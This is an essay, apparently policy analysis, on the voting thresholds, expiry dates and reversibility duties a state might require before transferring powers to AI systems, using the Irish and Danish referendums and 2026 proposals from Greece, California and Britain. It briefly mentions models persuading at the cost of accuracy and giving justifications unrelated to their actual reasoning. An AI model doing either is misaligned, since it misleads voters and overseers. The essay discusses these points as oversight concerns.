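The best-known argument that a crowd can answer a difficult question is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter is more likely than not to identify it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

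Suppose 101 people vote on whether to let an AI system decide benefit claims, and each has a 55% chance of judging correctly whether the system is good. The table shows how often the transfer would pass under a simple majority (51 votes) and under a two-thirds rule (68 votes). It also shows the results if each person has only a 45% chance of being right.

| How often each voter is right | The AI system is | Passes with 51 votes | Passes with 68 votes |
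|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Good | 84% | 0.8% |
| 55% | Bad | 16% | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 45% | Good | 16% | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 45% | Bad | 84% | 0.8% |

Under a simple majority, slightly competent voters make fairly good decisions as a group, while slightly incompetent voters make bad ones. The two-thirds rule prevents nearly all mistaken approvals, but only because it blocks almost all approvals. Even with competent voters, it would reject more than 99% of good systems.

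When a proposal does reach two-thirds, the result is strong evidence about its quality, but whether that evidence is favorable depends on how accurate the voters are. If they are right 55% of the time, a good system is about 1,500 times as likely as a bad one to get 68 votes. If they are right only 45% of the time, that ratio is reversed. A supermajority is therefore reassuring only if there is another reason to think that the voters are better than chance.

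The assumption of independence fails most clearly in a national campaign. Suppose the 101 voters each follow one of three newspapers, each newspaper is right 55% of the time, and any two of them have enough readers to decide the vote. The majority is then right 57% of the time, hardly more often than one person. Most campaigns fall between these examples, because people hear the same slogans but also think for themselves.

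A widely believed falsehood can also make the average voter less than 50% likely to choose the right answer. Some people vote in a referendum based on a different question, such as whether they like the government.

Finally, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and many questions about transfers do not have one. Voters can be right or wrong about whether an AI system wrongly refuses more claims than caseworkers do. But whether people should accept a few more wrong refusals in return for having a person decide is a question of values, and a vote on it measures what people want.

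### Ireland votes twice on the Lisbon Treaty

On 12 June 2008, Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Lisbon by 53.4% to 46.6%, on a turnout of 53.1%. In the days after the vote, Flash Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008) asked 2,000 people whether and how they had voted, and why. About a quarter of No voters said they did not know enough about the treaty, which was the most common reason for voting No. Others wanted to protect Irish identity, neutrality, low taxes or the country's seat on the European Commission. Protests against the government's policies made up about 4% of the reasons No voters gave.

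Ignorance was a more prominent reason in a larger government survey in July. According to the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Post Lisbon Treaty Referendum Research Findings* (2008), 42% of No voters cited a lack of knowledge, information or understanding. The two surveys asked and sorted their questions differently. By July, people had also been hearing for six weeks that voters had not understood the treaty, which may have influenced how they explained their own vote.

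No voters were also far more likely to believe that the treaty would bring conscription into a European army and end Irish control over abortion, neither of which was in it. But Yes voters did not necessarily understand the treaty any better. The Department of Foreign Affairs found that much of the Yes vote came from a general liking for the EU, and that 22% of Yes voters had followed someone's advice, most often the government's. Flash Eurobarometer found that 57% of Yes voters thought the No campaign had been more convincing.

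Voting No because you do not understand a proposal is not foolish when a Yes would be harder to reverse, and campaigners for a No vote urged people to do this. But such a vote does not show whether the treaty was good or what the government should change.

As a concession between the votes, the EU governments promised to use an option in the treaty that let every state keep its commissioner. They also gave Ireland legal guarantees that the treaty did not affect its rules on abortion, its tax rates or its military neutrality, but these mainly corrected or ruled out readings of the treaty that had worried No voters. The treaty's text did not change. Meanwhile, the financial crisis hit Ireland hard, and unemployment roughly doubled.

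On 2 October 2009, 67.1% voted Yes on a turnout of about 59%. If 1.6 million people had voted independently, chance would have moved the result by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The 20-point swing must have come from causes that affected many voters at once, but the two results do not show how much of it came from better information and how much from fear of being isolated in a crisis.

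Critics complained that the government had asked again until it got the answer it wanted, and nobody did propose a third vote after the Yes. But three-quarters or more of No voters had told Flash Eurobarometer that a No result would put Ireland in a strong position to renegotiate, and to some extent it did. This fits Trueblood's view of a referendum as one stage in a negotiation with representatives.

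### Denmark votes on a patent court

Denmark's vote on the Unified Patent Court involved a question closer to those AI would raise, because few people have any experience of patent litigation. The government needed the support of five-sixths of parliament to avoid a referendum. According to the Copenhagen Post's *Majority supports joining EU patent court*, it could not get it because the left-wing Red-Green Alliance and the right-wing Danish People's Party were opposed.

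Danes voted on 25 May 2014, the same day as the elections to the European Parliament. The official count was 62.5% in favour on a turnout of 55.85%, as Vestager (2014) reported to the Danish parliament in *Resultatet af folkeafstemningen den 25. maj 2014*. Another 77,722 people, about 3% of those who turned out, cast blank ballots. Some of them had probably come for the European election and had no view on patents.

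At that turnout, the No side needed about 56% of the valid votes to reach 30% of the electorate, the share Denmark required to block joining the court. Denmark could therefore have joined even if 55% had voted No. Qvortrup and Trueblood list a Danish rule of this kind among their examples of turnout requirements, but it makes change easier when few people vote, and they want the opposite.

Fenger (2026), in *Policy-specific information and voter competence in direct democracy*, measured what voters knew using surveys of the same people before and after four Danish referendums on Europe, including this one. Each survey included four to seven factual questions about the issue. Before each campaign, respondents on average answered fewer than half correctly. Afterward, the average score was 10 to 19 percentage points higher.

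Fenger also lists the relative gains, which, read in chronological order, put the rise for the patent court at 58%. Since the score rose by no more than 19 points, people on average knew at most about a third of the answers before the campaign and about half after it. That is a considerable improvement in a few weeks, but the average voter still lacked about half of the facts that researchers thought worth asking about.

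People with less education and less interest in the EU learned roughly as much as everyone else. News coverage mattered more. In three of the four campaigns, including this one, people learned about 10 points more on topics that newspapers covered heavily than on other topics. Voters can therefore learn about a technical question, but mostly the parts that journalists choose to report.

How informed voters feel may reflect the strength of their opinions more than their knowledge. *Context matters* (Finke and Beach, 2023) compares Denmark's 2015 vote on EU justice cooperation, which was fairly technical, with its 2022 vote on defence cooperation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before the 2015 campaign, a voter with moderate views on the EU had about a 70% chance of being undecided, compared with 39% in 2022. In both years, most people with extreme views for or against the EU already felt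 they had enough information.

Difficult questions also seem to make voters more cautious. *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, which combines official Swiss voting booklets with surveys, estimates that moving from a fairly simple proposal to a very complex one lowers approval by 5.6 percentage points. A proposal that 62% would support in simple form might get about 56% in complex form. It would still pass under a simple majority, but its complexity would make it fail under a 60% rule.

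The choice of threshold would have mattered in both countries:

| Vote | Yes share | Yes votes as a share of the electorate | With a 60% rule and half the electorate voting | With a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2008 | 46.6% | 25% | Fails | Fails |
| Ireland, 2009 | 67.1% | 39% | Passes | Just passes |
| Denmark, 2014 | 62.5% | 34% | Passes | Fails |

If Yes votes had needed to reach 40% of the electorate, as Denmark requires for constitutional amendments, all three proposals would have failed. None of these rules would have required anyone to know more about the treaty or the court.

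### Can voters be better prepared?

Governments can try to give voters neutral information. In 1995 the Irish Supreme Court held in *McKenna* that the government may not spend public money to promote one side of a referendum. Ireland then created an independent commission to explain referendum proposals, and its Electoral Commission does this work today. Yet in a Flash Eurobarometer survey, 54% of people who had not voted because they lacked information said they would have liked to get it from the Irish government, which already had a position on the treaty.

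Denmark planned to give public money to campaigners through a separate board, according to the minister's reply (*Besvarelse af spørgsmål 6 ad KOM (2011) 0215*, 2013). The business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet) also published its own leaflet, in which it told voters, for example, that the reform would not change what could be patented and that after a No vote, Danish firms would have to bring cases about the common patent abroad. Opponents of the patent court complained that the ministry's campaign was not neutral, but the parliamentary ombudsman found no grounds for an investigation (*Anvendelse af embedsværket til oplysningskampagne om folkeafstemning om patentdomstol*, 2014).

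A neutral body can correct a claim about what a text contains, such as the claim about conscription. It is harder to be neutral about what will happen after the vote, which is most of what voters need to know about an AI system. The body could at least publish how often the system and the existing caseworkers reach the wrong result on the same test files, broken down by type of claimant. But the supplier would have to let it run the tests.

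Citizens' assemblies instead choose a small group of people at random and give them time to study a question. British Columbia's proposal for a new electoral system came from an assembly of 160 citizens who had worked on it for most of a year and supported it almost unanimously. In the 2005 referendum, 57% of voters supported the proposal, which was surprisingly high for a complicated system that the main parties had not campaigned for. When the province held a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%, so the assembly's influence may not have lasted.

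Ireland's record is mixed too. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. Another assembly later proposed new constitutional wording on the family and care, but the government put its own wording to voters, who rejected both amendments in 2024 by more than two to one.

An assembly suits a decision about AI fairly well. Its members could watch a benefits system process real files, question the people who built it and talk to claimants it had refused. They would still depend on the organisers' choice of experts and on what the supplier was willing to show them. Other voters would have to trust the assembly's conclusions, or at least read them, so it would make the whole electorate more competent only if enough people knew about it and believed nobody had steered it.

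### Do legislators understand these questions better?

Members of parliament have staff, committees and the power to call witnesses. Studying legislation is their job, but they don't always do it. Brian Cowen, the Irish prime minister who led the Yes campaign in 2008, admitted he had not read the Lisbon Treaty from cover to cover. The Bundestag first approved the patent court with only about 35 members in the chamber. In Denmark, 2.3 million people voted on the same court.

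Most members follow their party on subjects they have not studied. This is often sensible, since nobody can master every bill, but it makes their votes less independent than the jury theorem assumes. A parliament of 179 members divided among three disciplined parties, any two of which form a majority, is in the same position as the voters with three newspapers. Voters follow parties too. In a Californian experiment described by Egger and Magni-Berton, people who changed how they intended to vote on a sports-betting proposal tended to follow their party's advice, even against their original intention.

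A parliament's clearest advantage is that it can change the proposal. A committee that learns that an AI system wrongly rejects claims from people with mental illness can exclude those claims, demand another test or postpone the vote. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the proposal. Parliament is therefore better placed to work out the terms of a technical transfer, even if its members know little more than the public when they start.

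Voters are better able to answer questions that need less technical knowledge. They can decide whether a person should be able to overrule a model, even if they cannot judge how it weighs medical records. Voters in the Irish and Danish referendums had to give a single answer on a whole treaty, which made it hard for them to say which part they objected to.

### When AI supplies the campaign

AI would produce much of what people read about a referendum on AI, a problem the Lisbon vote did not have. Egger and Magni-Berton describe a study in which Maud Reveilhac and Davide Morselli tested ChatGPT on four Swiss ballot proposals. Its positions varied with the version of ChatGPT and the language of the question. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their particular answers matter little. But if a supplier changed its model during a campaign, people who asked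 in March and people who asked in April might get different advice about the same proposal.

AI can also persuade people. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. A campaign that cares only about winning therefore has a reason to use these methods even if they produce some errors.

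If a million voters ask the same model whether an AI system should run the benefits office, a mistake in its answer could affect all of them in the same direction, as in the newspaper example if there were only one newspaper. A false claim is also harder to correct when it is made in a private conversation than on a poster. Irish officials could answer the rumour about conscription because they could hear it, but nobody can answer a false claim that a chatbot made to one person at home.

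The company that makes the chatbot may also want the contract that people are voting on. Danish campaigners objected when a ministry explained its own patent reform, and they would have more reason to object if the system whose powers were at stake explained the proposal. Even if the company intends no bias, the training text may have made the model's answers favourable to AI.

The same chatbots could help the people whom earlier campaigns failed. In Ireland's 2008 referendum, 52% of those who did not vote said they had not fully understood the issues. A chatbot can answer a question about patent fees or appeal rights that no newspaper has covered, in as much detail as the person wants. An electoral commission could ask the main chatbots a few hundred common questions each week of the campaign, in every official language, and publish the mistakes. These tests would miss errors that appear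 only in long or personal conversations, but voters would at least know which chatbots had got the basic facts wrong.

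## What a threshold for transfers to AI would contain

Greek voters will soon elect a parliament that will decide whether to add a clause about AI to the constitution, and Californians may get to vote on an amendment about AI and law-making. The British government wants other governments to agree that humans must stay in control of AI. All three proposals date from 2026, and none sets the number of people who must agree before a government hands a power to an AI system.

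### What Greece, California and Britain propose

Papadopoulos (2026) reports in *Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform* that the Greek government wants to revise 33 articles of the constitution. One change would add Article 5B, which AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026) translates as "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", followed by a requirement to reduce AI's risks and make full use of its advantages.

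Two successive parliaments must approve a revision, with an election between them. If an article gets at least 180 of the 300 votes in both of the first parliament's ballots, 151 are enough in the next parliament, according to Proto Thema's *Step by step constitutional revision in Greece* (2026). If it gets between 151 and 179 in either ballot, it needs 180 in the next parliament. According to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026), the AI clause got 161 votes in both ballots, the second on 16 September, so it will need 180. Another 37 members voted "present", which Skai.gr describes as declining to take a position for now. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, plans to hold the election in spring 2027, according to Carassava's *Mitsotakis Rules Out Snap Election, Eyes Spring 2027 Vote* (2026). Some scholars think the whole revision would lapse if the new parliament cannot form a government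 and dissolves at once.

The clause places its duty on AI, which no court can punish, rather than on ministers. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, calls it a long-term guardrail. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned in the newspaper To Vima that a vague reference to AI would be only symbolic. He wants enforceable duties, such as keeping decisions about people's rights open to challenge and attributable to a human authority. Judges could still derive legal rules from the clause, as German judges have derived many from the inviolability of human dignity. But Greece already requires 180 votes to vest constitutional powers in an international organisation, and Article 5B would not extend that requirement to AI.

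The Californian proposal is narrower and stricter. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law that broke this rule would be invalid, but legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then of the voters.

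Krell did not explain how to establish that AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objects that such a rule needs "a level of precision" about what it forbids and whom it applies to. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill on rental deposits, changes two words, and persuades 50 colleagues to vote for it. If their votes count as a human decision, the amendment would almost never invalidate anything. If they don't, a court would have to ask each member how hard they had thought about the bill. It is not clear why a court should ask this only about bills from a chatbot, since, as NPR points out, members also adopt bills written by lobbyists nearly unchanged.

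California law already requires an inventory of high-risk systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking". This definition groups the two kinds of system together, which works for an inventory, but Krell's amendment has to distinguish systems that assist human decisions from those that replace them.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI does good. These guardrails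 mostly concern how companies build AI, not what tasks governments give it, so a ministry could satisfy all four while handing every benefit decision to a system that follows instructions.

Krell's amendment is the closest of the three to a threshold. If it were adopted, California could hand law-making to AI only by amending the constitution again, which would take another popular vote. The amendment would not cover agencies or courts. The British principle that humans must "always retain control" would rule out some transfers, but it does not specify which ones.

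### What should count as a transfer?

Denmark's five-sixths rule did not apply to the Treaty of Lisbon. A threshold for transfers to AI could fail in the same way if its trigger is badly defined.

The threshold could be a list of powers, like the list of treaty changes in Britain's European Union Act 2011. Officials can check a list quickly, but a list alone cannot distinguish a system that drafts a letter about a claim from one that decides the claim. A test of who really decides can make that distinction, but it leads to long arguments about evidence.

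Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to assess an automated system's impact before putting it into service, and to update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only support a decision, so having an official sign the decision does not exempt a department. The assessment produces a score that places each system at one of four levels. For a system at the highest level, a department needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, according to draft guidance in the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*.

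The Canadian rule has a graded trigger and already applies to software. But ministers give the final permission, so the government authorises itself. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers reversibility only in the sense of whether a decision can be reversed for the person affected. A department could score low because every refusal is open to appeal, even if it no longer employed anyone who could decide a claim. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive does not properly address whether there is a good reason to automate at all.

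A trigger for constitutional purposes could work in two steps:

1. The government needs an ordinary law if an AI system makes or in practice determines decisions that use a listed power and leave a choice. The list would include imprisoning people, using force, taxing, imposing penalties, granting or refusing benefits and legal status, and making binding rules.
2. It needs a special majority if, in addition, the state could not take the work back within a year, or if the decisions concern life or liberty.

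The special majority is reserved for these transfers because the case for supermajorities depends on transfers being hard to undo. The exception for life and liberty exists because a wrong decision may be impossible to put right for the person affected, even if the state can easily replace the system.

The phrase "in practice determines" needs a measurable test, or it will be open to Calo's objection. An independent auditor could plant errors in an agency's files and count how many its officials catch. If the law set the pass mark at 80%, an agency whose officials caught fewer than 40 of 50 planted errors would need legislation. That figure is arbitrary, but a fixed pass mark is harder to manipulate than each agency's own judgment of whether its staff are paying attention.

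### Powers that no vote should transfer

Ireland lets the people approve any transfer, while Germany forbids some transfers however large the majority in parliament. The Irish approach respects voters more, but the German one protects future voters. A permanent list of forbidden transfers can also bind those future voters to an earlier mistake, however, and the German court's list of five sensitive areas is less convincing now than when it was written.

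A shorter list would follow from the principle that a state should not transfer the powers it would need to take the others back. An AI system could never decide how far its own powers extend, who may vote, or who won an election. It could not hear the final appeal against its own decisions. It could not cast the parliamentary votes needed to remove it, which is a better reason for Krell's amendment than the general value of human experience. It also could not command armed force inside the country, since a government might need the police or the army to switch it off.

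I would not add taxation to the threshold, because a parliament that still controls the law, the courts and the police can set the taxes again. Somebody would argue that the principle covers taxation, since a state also needs money to rebuild a ministry.

These bans could be ordinary constitutional provisions, which a later generation could amend, or they could be permanent, like Germany's eternity clause. Permanence seems justified for the ban on an AI system extending its own powers, because lifting it once could mean that nobody ever votes on the matter again. The case for making the other bans permanent is weaker, because people who lifted them would at least know what they were giving up.

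### Who has to agree, and for how long?

For transfers that the constitution allows but makes difficult, the obvious choices are a two-thirds vote in parliament or a referendum. Parliament can change a proposal after hearing evidence, while voters have a stronger claim to decide what happens to a power that belongs to them. Holding a referendum on each software system would make little sense, but a country could ask voters one question about a whole class of systems, such as whether a machine may ever send someone to prison, and let parliament decide on the individual systems.

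Another option is to require transfers to AI to go through a procedure like the one Greece uses to amend its constitution. This would suit AI better than the clause Greece is now using that procedure to adopt. Two successive parliaments, with an election in between, would have to approve a transfer, one by three-fifths of all its members and the other by half, in either order. Voters would get a say without having to study the AI system, and the state would have time to test it on a small scale. But the delay could be as long as four years, and a party with 60% of the seats could start the process alone.

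An expiry date means that a transfer's supporters have to find the votes to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find the votes to stop it. The British Parliament has put expiry dates on the laws governing its army for centuries. It has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years, or the legal basis of military discipline lapses. No modern Parliament has refused, so renewal can become routine. But at each renewal a minister has to answer questions about the army in Parliament, and opponents know in advance when that will happen.

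Five years is also a reasonable period for AI, though approval of updates in the meantime is a separate matter. A simple majority could renew the transfer if the ministry has shown that it could still do the work itself, but renewal should require the special majority again if the ministry has lost that ability. This would give ministries a reason to keep their expertise, because losing it would make renewal harder.

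An expiry date is credible only if there is a workable plan for when it arrives. If parliament is deadlocked on that day, claimants will still need their benefits. The law could allow one non-renewable extension of six months while the work goes back to people.

### Taking a power back and going to court

A simple majority should be legally able to end a transfer at any time, even if starting it took more. For that to be possible in practice, somebody must still know how to do the work. Canadian departments may need contingency plans and backup systems for higher-impact systems, according to Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Such plans are a start, but a system failure usually lasts days, while a government that takes a power back must do the work permanently.

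Keeping people in practice need not be very expensive. Replacing a system that decides 10,000 benefit claims a day would take about 670 caseworkers, but leaving a random 5% of the claims to people would take only 33. If each experienced caseworker could train four newcomers in six months, those 33 would become 165 after half a year and 825 after a full year, more than the 670 needed. An agency that had kept no caseworkers would have no one to train new ones. The sample has to be random, because caseworkers who saw only simple claims would not learn to handle the rest. The state would also need its own copy of the model and records in a format that other systems can read.

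These duties mean little unless somebody can enforce them. A person refused by the system has the clearest grievance but may not know that AI was involved. Members of parliament can see the wider pattern, but if only a majority can sue, the rule won't restrain that majority. Ireland lets any citizen sue, and Crotty's case shows the value of that. The safest course is to let the affected person or a fifth of the members of parliament sue, and to let any citizen sue if neither has done so. A court could dismiss hopeless cases early.

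A threshold for transfers to AI should not copy one proposal in the Greek package. According to The Press Project, the governing party wants a special court to review bills before they become law, at the request of the president, the cabinet or parliament. If that court found a bill constitutional, its finding would bind all other courts. This is tolerable for a statute whose words stay the same, but an AI system may behave differently two years after the court approved the law authorizing it.

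A threshold would also need a remedy for transfers made without the required approval. Krell's amendment would invalidate the whole law, which is drastic but manageable for a single statute. Invalidating four years of benefit decisions at once might harm the people the court meant to protect. The court could instead order the agency to reconsider refusals on request and give it a fixed period to get the missing approval or hand the work back.

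### Tax, sentencing and armed force

The table applies this design to three uses of AI.

| | Automated tax assessment | AI sentencing | AI command of armed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger apply? | No, while the program only applies fixed rules | Yes, if judges rarely depart from the output for reasons of their own | Yes |
| Is any part barred completely? | No | The final appeal | Force inside the country |
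| Who must agree? | Nobody beyond the usual tax law | A special majority, after a referendum on the principle | A special majority |
| When does approval expire? | It doesn't | After five years | After one year |
| What is the way back? | Inspectors who can redo the calculation | Judges who still sentence a random share of cases | Human command, with slower defences |
| Who would probably sue? | The taxpayer | The defendant | Members of parliament |

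A threshold that covered the use of AI to assess taxes would be too broad. The tax authority would need an ordinary law only if it also let the program make choices, such as how large a penalty a careless taxpayer deserves. It would need a special majority if it could no longer make those choices itself. Even when neither requirement applies, the authority should keep some inspectors so that the state does not depend on others to check its tax bills.

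A court may show judges an AI system's recommended sentence without any special vote if the judges still decide for themselves, and the planted errors would show whether they do. A justice ministry could therefore either give judges enough time and information to disagree with the system, or ask parliament for permission to let the system decide. It would need that permission even if judges still formally issued the sentences.

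Suppose parliament did give permission, and an AI system sentenced a defendant to 20 years shortly before its authority expired. The sentence would outlast the authority by almost two decades. A prisoner in that position should be able to ask a judge for a new sentence, at least if parliament let the transfer lapse because the system had proved unfair. A country seems to have little reason to hurry into such a transfer. More consistent sentences would be a gain, but faster sentencing would not make a rival state stronger, and a parliament that waits can learn from another country's experiment.

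Armed force is the hardest case, partly because "command" covers very different decisions. Since about 1980, navies have used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The commander decides when to turn them on, and the guns then react faster than a person could. But people have plenty of time to choose which buildings to bomb over a month-long campaign, or to decide whether to start a war. In Germany, parliament's power to consent to each deployment of troops abroad already cannot be transferred.

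The design would also require a special majority for the missile defence, because the system affects human life and nobody could do its job by hand. A weapon that few people oppose should get two-thirds easily, even if the requirement may look excessive. Parliament could approve a class of purely defensive systems in one vote, with limits on where they may operate and what they may fire at. The annual vote would be a much more serious obstacle to letting AI choose targets, and I think it should be.

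Existing rules tend to exclude national security and defence. The 2021 version of the Canadian directive exempts national security systems, and the US inventory of AI uses leaves out the Defense Department. Governments have good reasons to keep the details of weapons secret, but a parliamentary committee can meet in private, and the public can know that a system has authority over targets without knowing how it recognises them. Members of parliament have to be able to sue because the people most affected may be foreigners or may have died.

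### Limited delegation with judicial review

An alternative approach would not require special majorities and would treat an AI system much like a government agency. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, develops this approach only for decisions about how to regulate AI, but the reasoning applies more widely.

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and may have somewhat different goals. Administrative law manages both problems without requiring legislators or judges to become experts. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts expect Congress to be very clear when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must then consult the public, consider the evidence and give its true reasons. A court can therefore check whether an agency ignored half of the studies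 on a pollutant, even if it cannot judge whether the limit the agency set is right.

Caputo would apply similar rules to AI. For example, an AI system could work out when a company should test its models for dangerous abilities, if people gave it clear guidance and an accountable person accepted or rejected the result. Some matters might be off limits, or at least require close human direction, because of their importance for human life. Caputo's examples are autonomous military AI and the thresholds for critical risks.

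If an AI system had a budget of €2 billion to reduce homelessness, parliament under this model could tell it to put families with children first without needing a two-thirds majority. The system would publish its plan each year, answer the public's comments and explain its choices. An official would have to approve any large shift of money. This model is quicker to set up and easier to adjust than a constitutional threshold, and it deals with everyday mistakes that a vote every five years would miss.

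Caputo presents the analysis as preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits some of AI's problems badly. The limit on delegation is the weakest part, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court did not strike down a single federal statute for lacking an intelligible principle in the ninety years after 1935. The duty to give reasons is stronger, but a language model can write a good justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's reasoning more closely than anyone can inspect an official's. That would be an advantage over human agencies, but it cannot be relied on yet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable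 proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

The two approaches also guard against different things. Courts reviewing an AI system's decisions would ask whether each one was reasonable. A system could pass that test for 20 years while the last people able to replace it retired, and no judge would have had a reason to intervene. A threshold would guard against that loss of control, but not against individual unreasonable decisions. I see no reason to choose between them. Consultation, judicial review and a duty to give reasons suit every system that exercises a listed power, and the special majority is an additional requirement for those that would be hard to remove.

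### Objections to a threshold

Governments could stay below the trigger by transferring authority in small steps. Norway's judges declined to require parliament to add up small transfers, partly because somebody would have to decide how many years to look back. Adding up transfers to software is easier, since only the systems running now matter. The test of whether the state can take the work back should therefore apply to a whole ministry. Suppose a ministry runs 12 systems, each of which 60 people could replace, and has 80 people in reserve. It would pass if an auditor examined the systems one at a time, but replacing all 12 would take 720 people.

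There may also be no formal act to challenge. Canada's directive largely solves this for software that a department adopts, because the department has to publish an assessment that a court could examine, but the official review found the timing of publication unclear. A stricter rule would let anyone refused by an unregistered system demand a fresh decision from a person. If an agency had refused 3,000 claims that way, reconsidering them all at half an hour each would take a caseworker 200 working days, so registering the system would be less work.

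In October, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions. No register would have recorded this, because Lee had adopted no system and signed no order giving Gemini authority. A threshold should not cover this kind of use either, because leaders have to be free to take advice, including bad advice. In this case the public found out and could judge the president for it.

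Competition between states is a more serious objection, since a country that waits for a two-thirds vote may fall behind one that doesn't. The objection is weak for taxes or prison sentences but strong for missile defence and cyberattacks. An emergency procedure would help if it let the government use a system for 60 days and then required the two-thirds vote. An international agreement would help more, though Britain's four guardrails would have to cover what governments do with AI as well as what companies build. The lack of proof that safety methods work also weakens the objection somewhat, because a state that hurriedly hands its army to a system it can't control does not obviously gain an advantage.

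A threshold would also delay some good systems. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in law-making, and the same may be true in benefit offices and courts. But most of what governments gain from computers comes from systems that would fall below the threshold. Greece's online platform handles matters from divorces to football tickets, and a platform that only processes applications under fixed rules would need no special vote. For systems above the threshold, the law could permit a trial on 5% of cases that ends after one year. If the trial goes well, its results would be the best argument the system's supporters could bring to parliament.

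The design has least to offer against power that moves to private companies. Where the state buys a system, parliament can require the supplier to allow audits, leave a working copy with the state and answer in court for its own failures. It could also require a new approval when the supplier or owner changes. These conditions would address Komaitis's concern about core state functions that run on privately controlled code. They would not address the broader worry of some Greek constitutional experts, who told AP that large technology platforms already have enough data and power to escape effective public oversight. If most people come to settle their disputes through a company's AI because the courts are slow, the courts will matter less, and a threshold cannot prevent this because it applies only to powers the state transfers.
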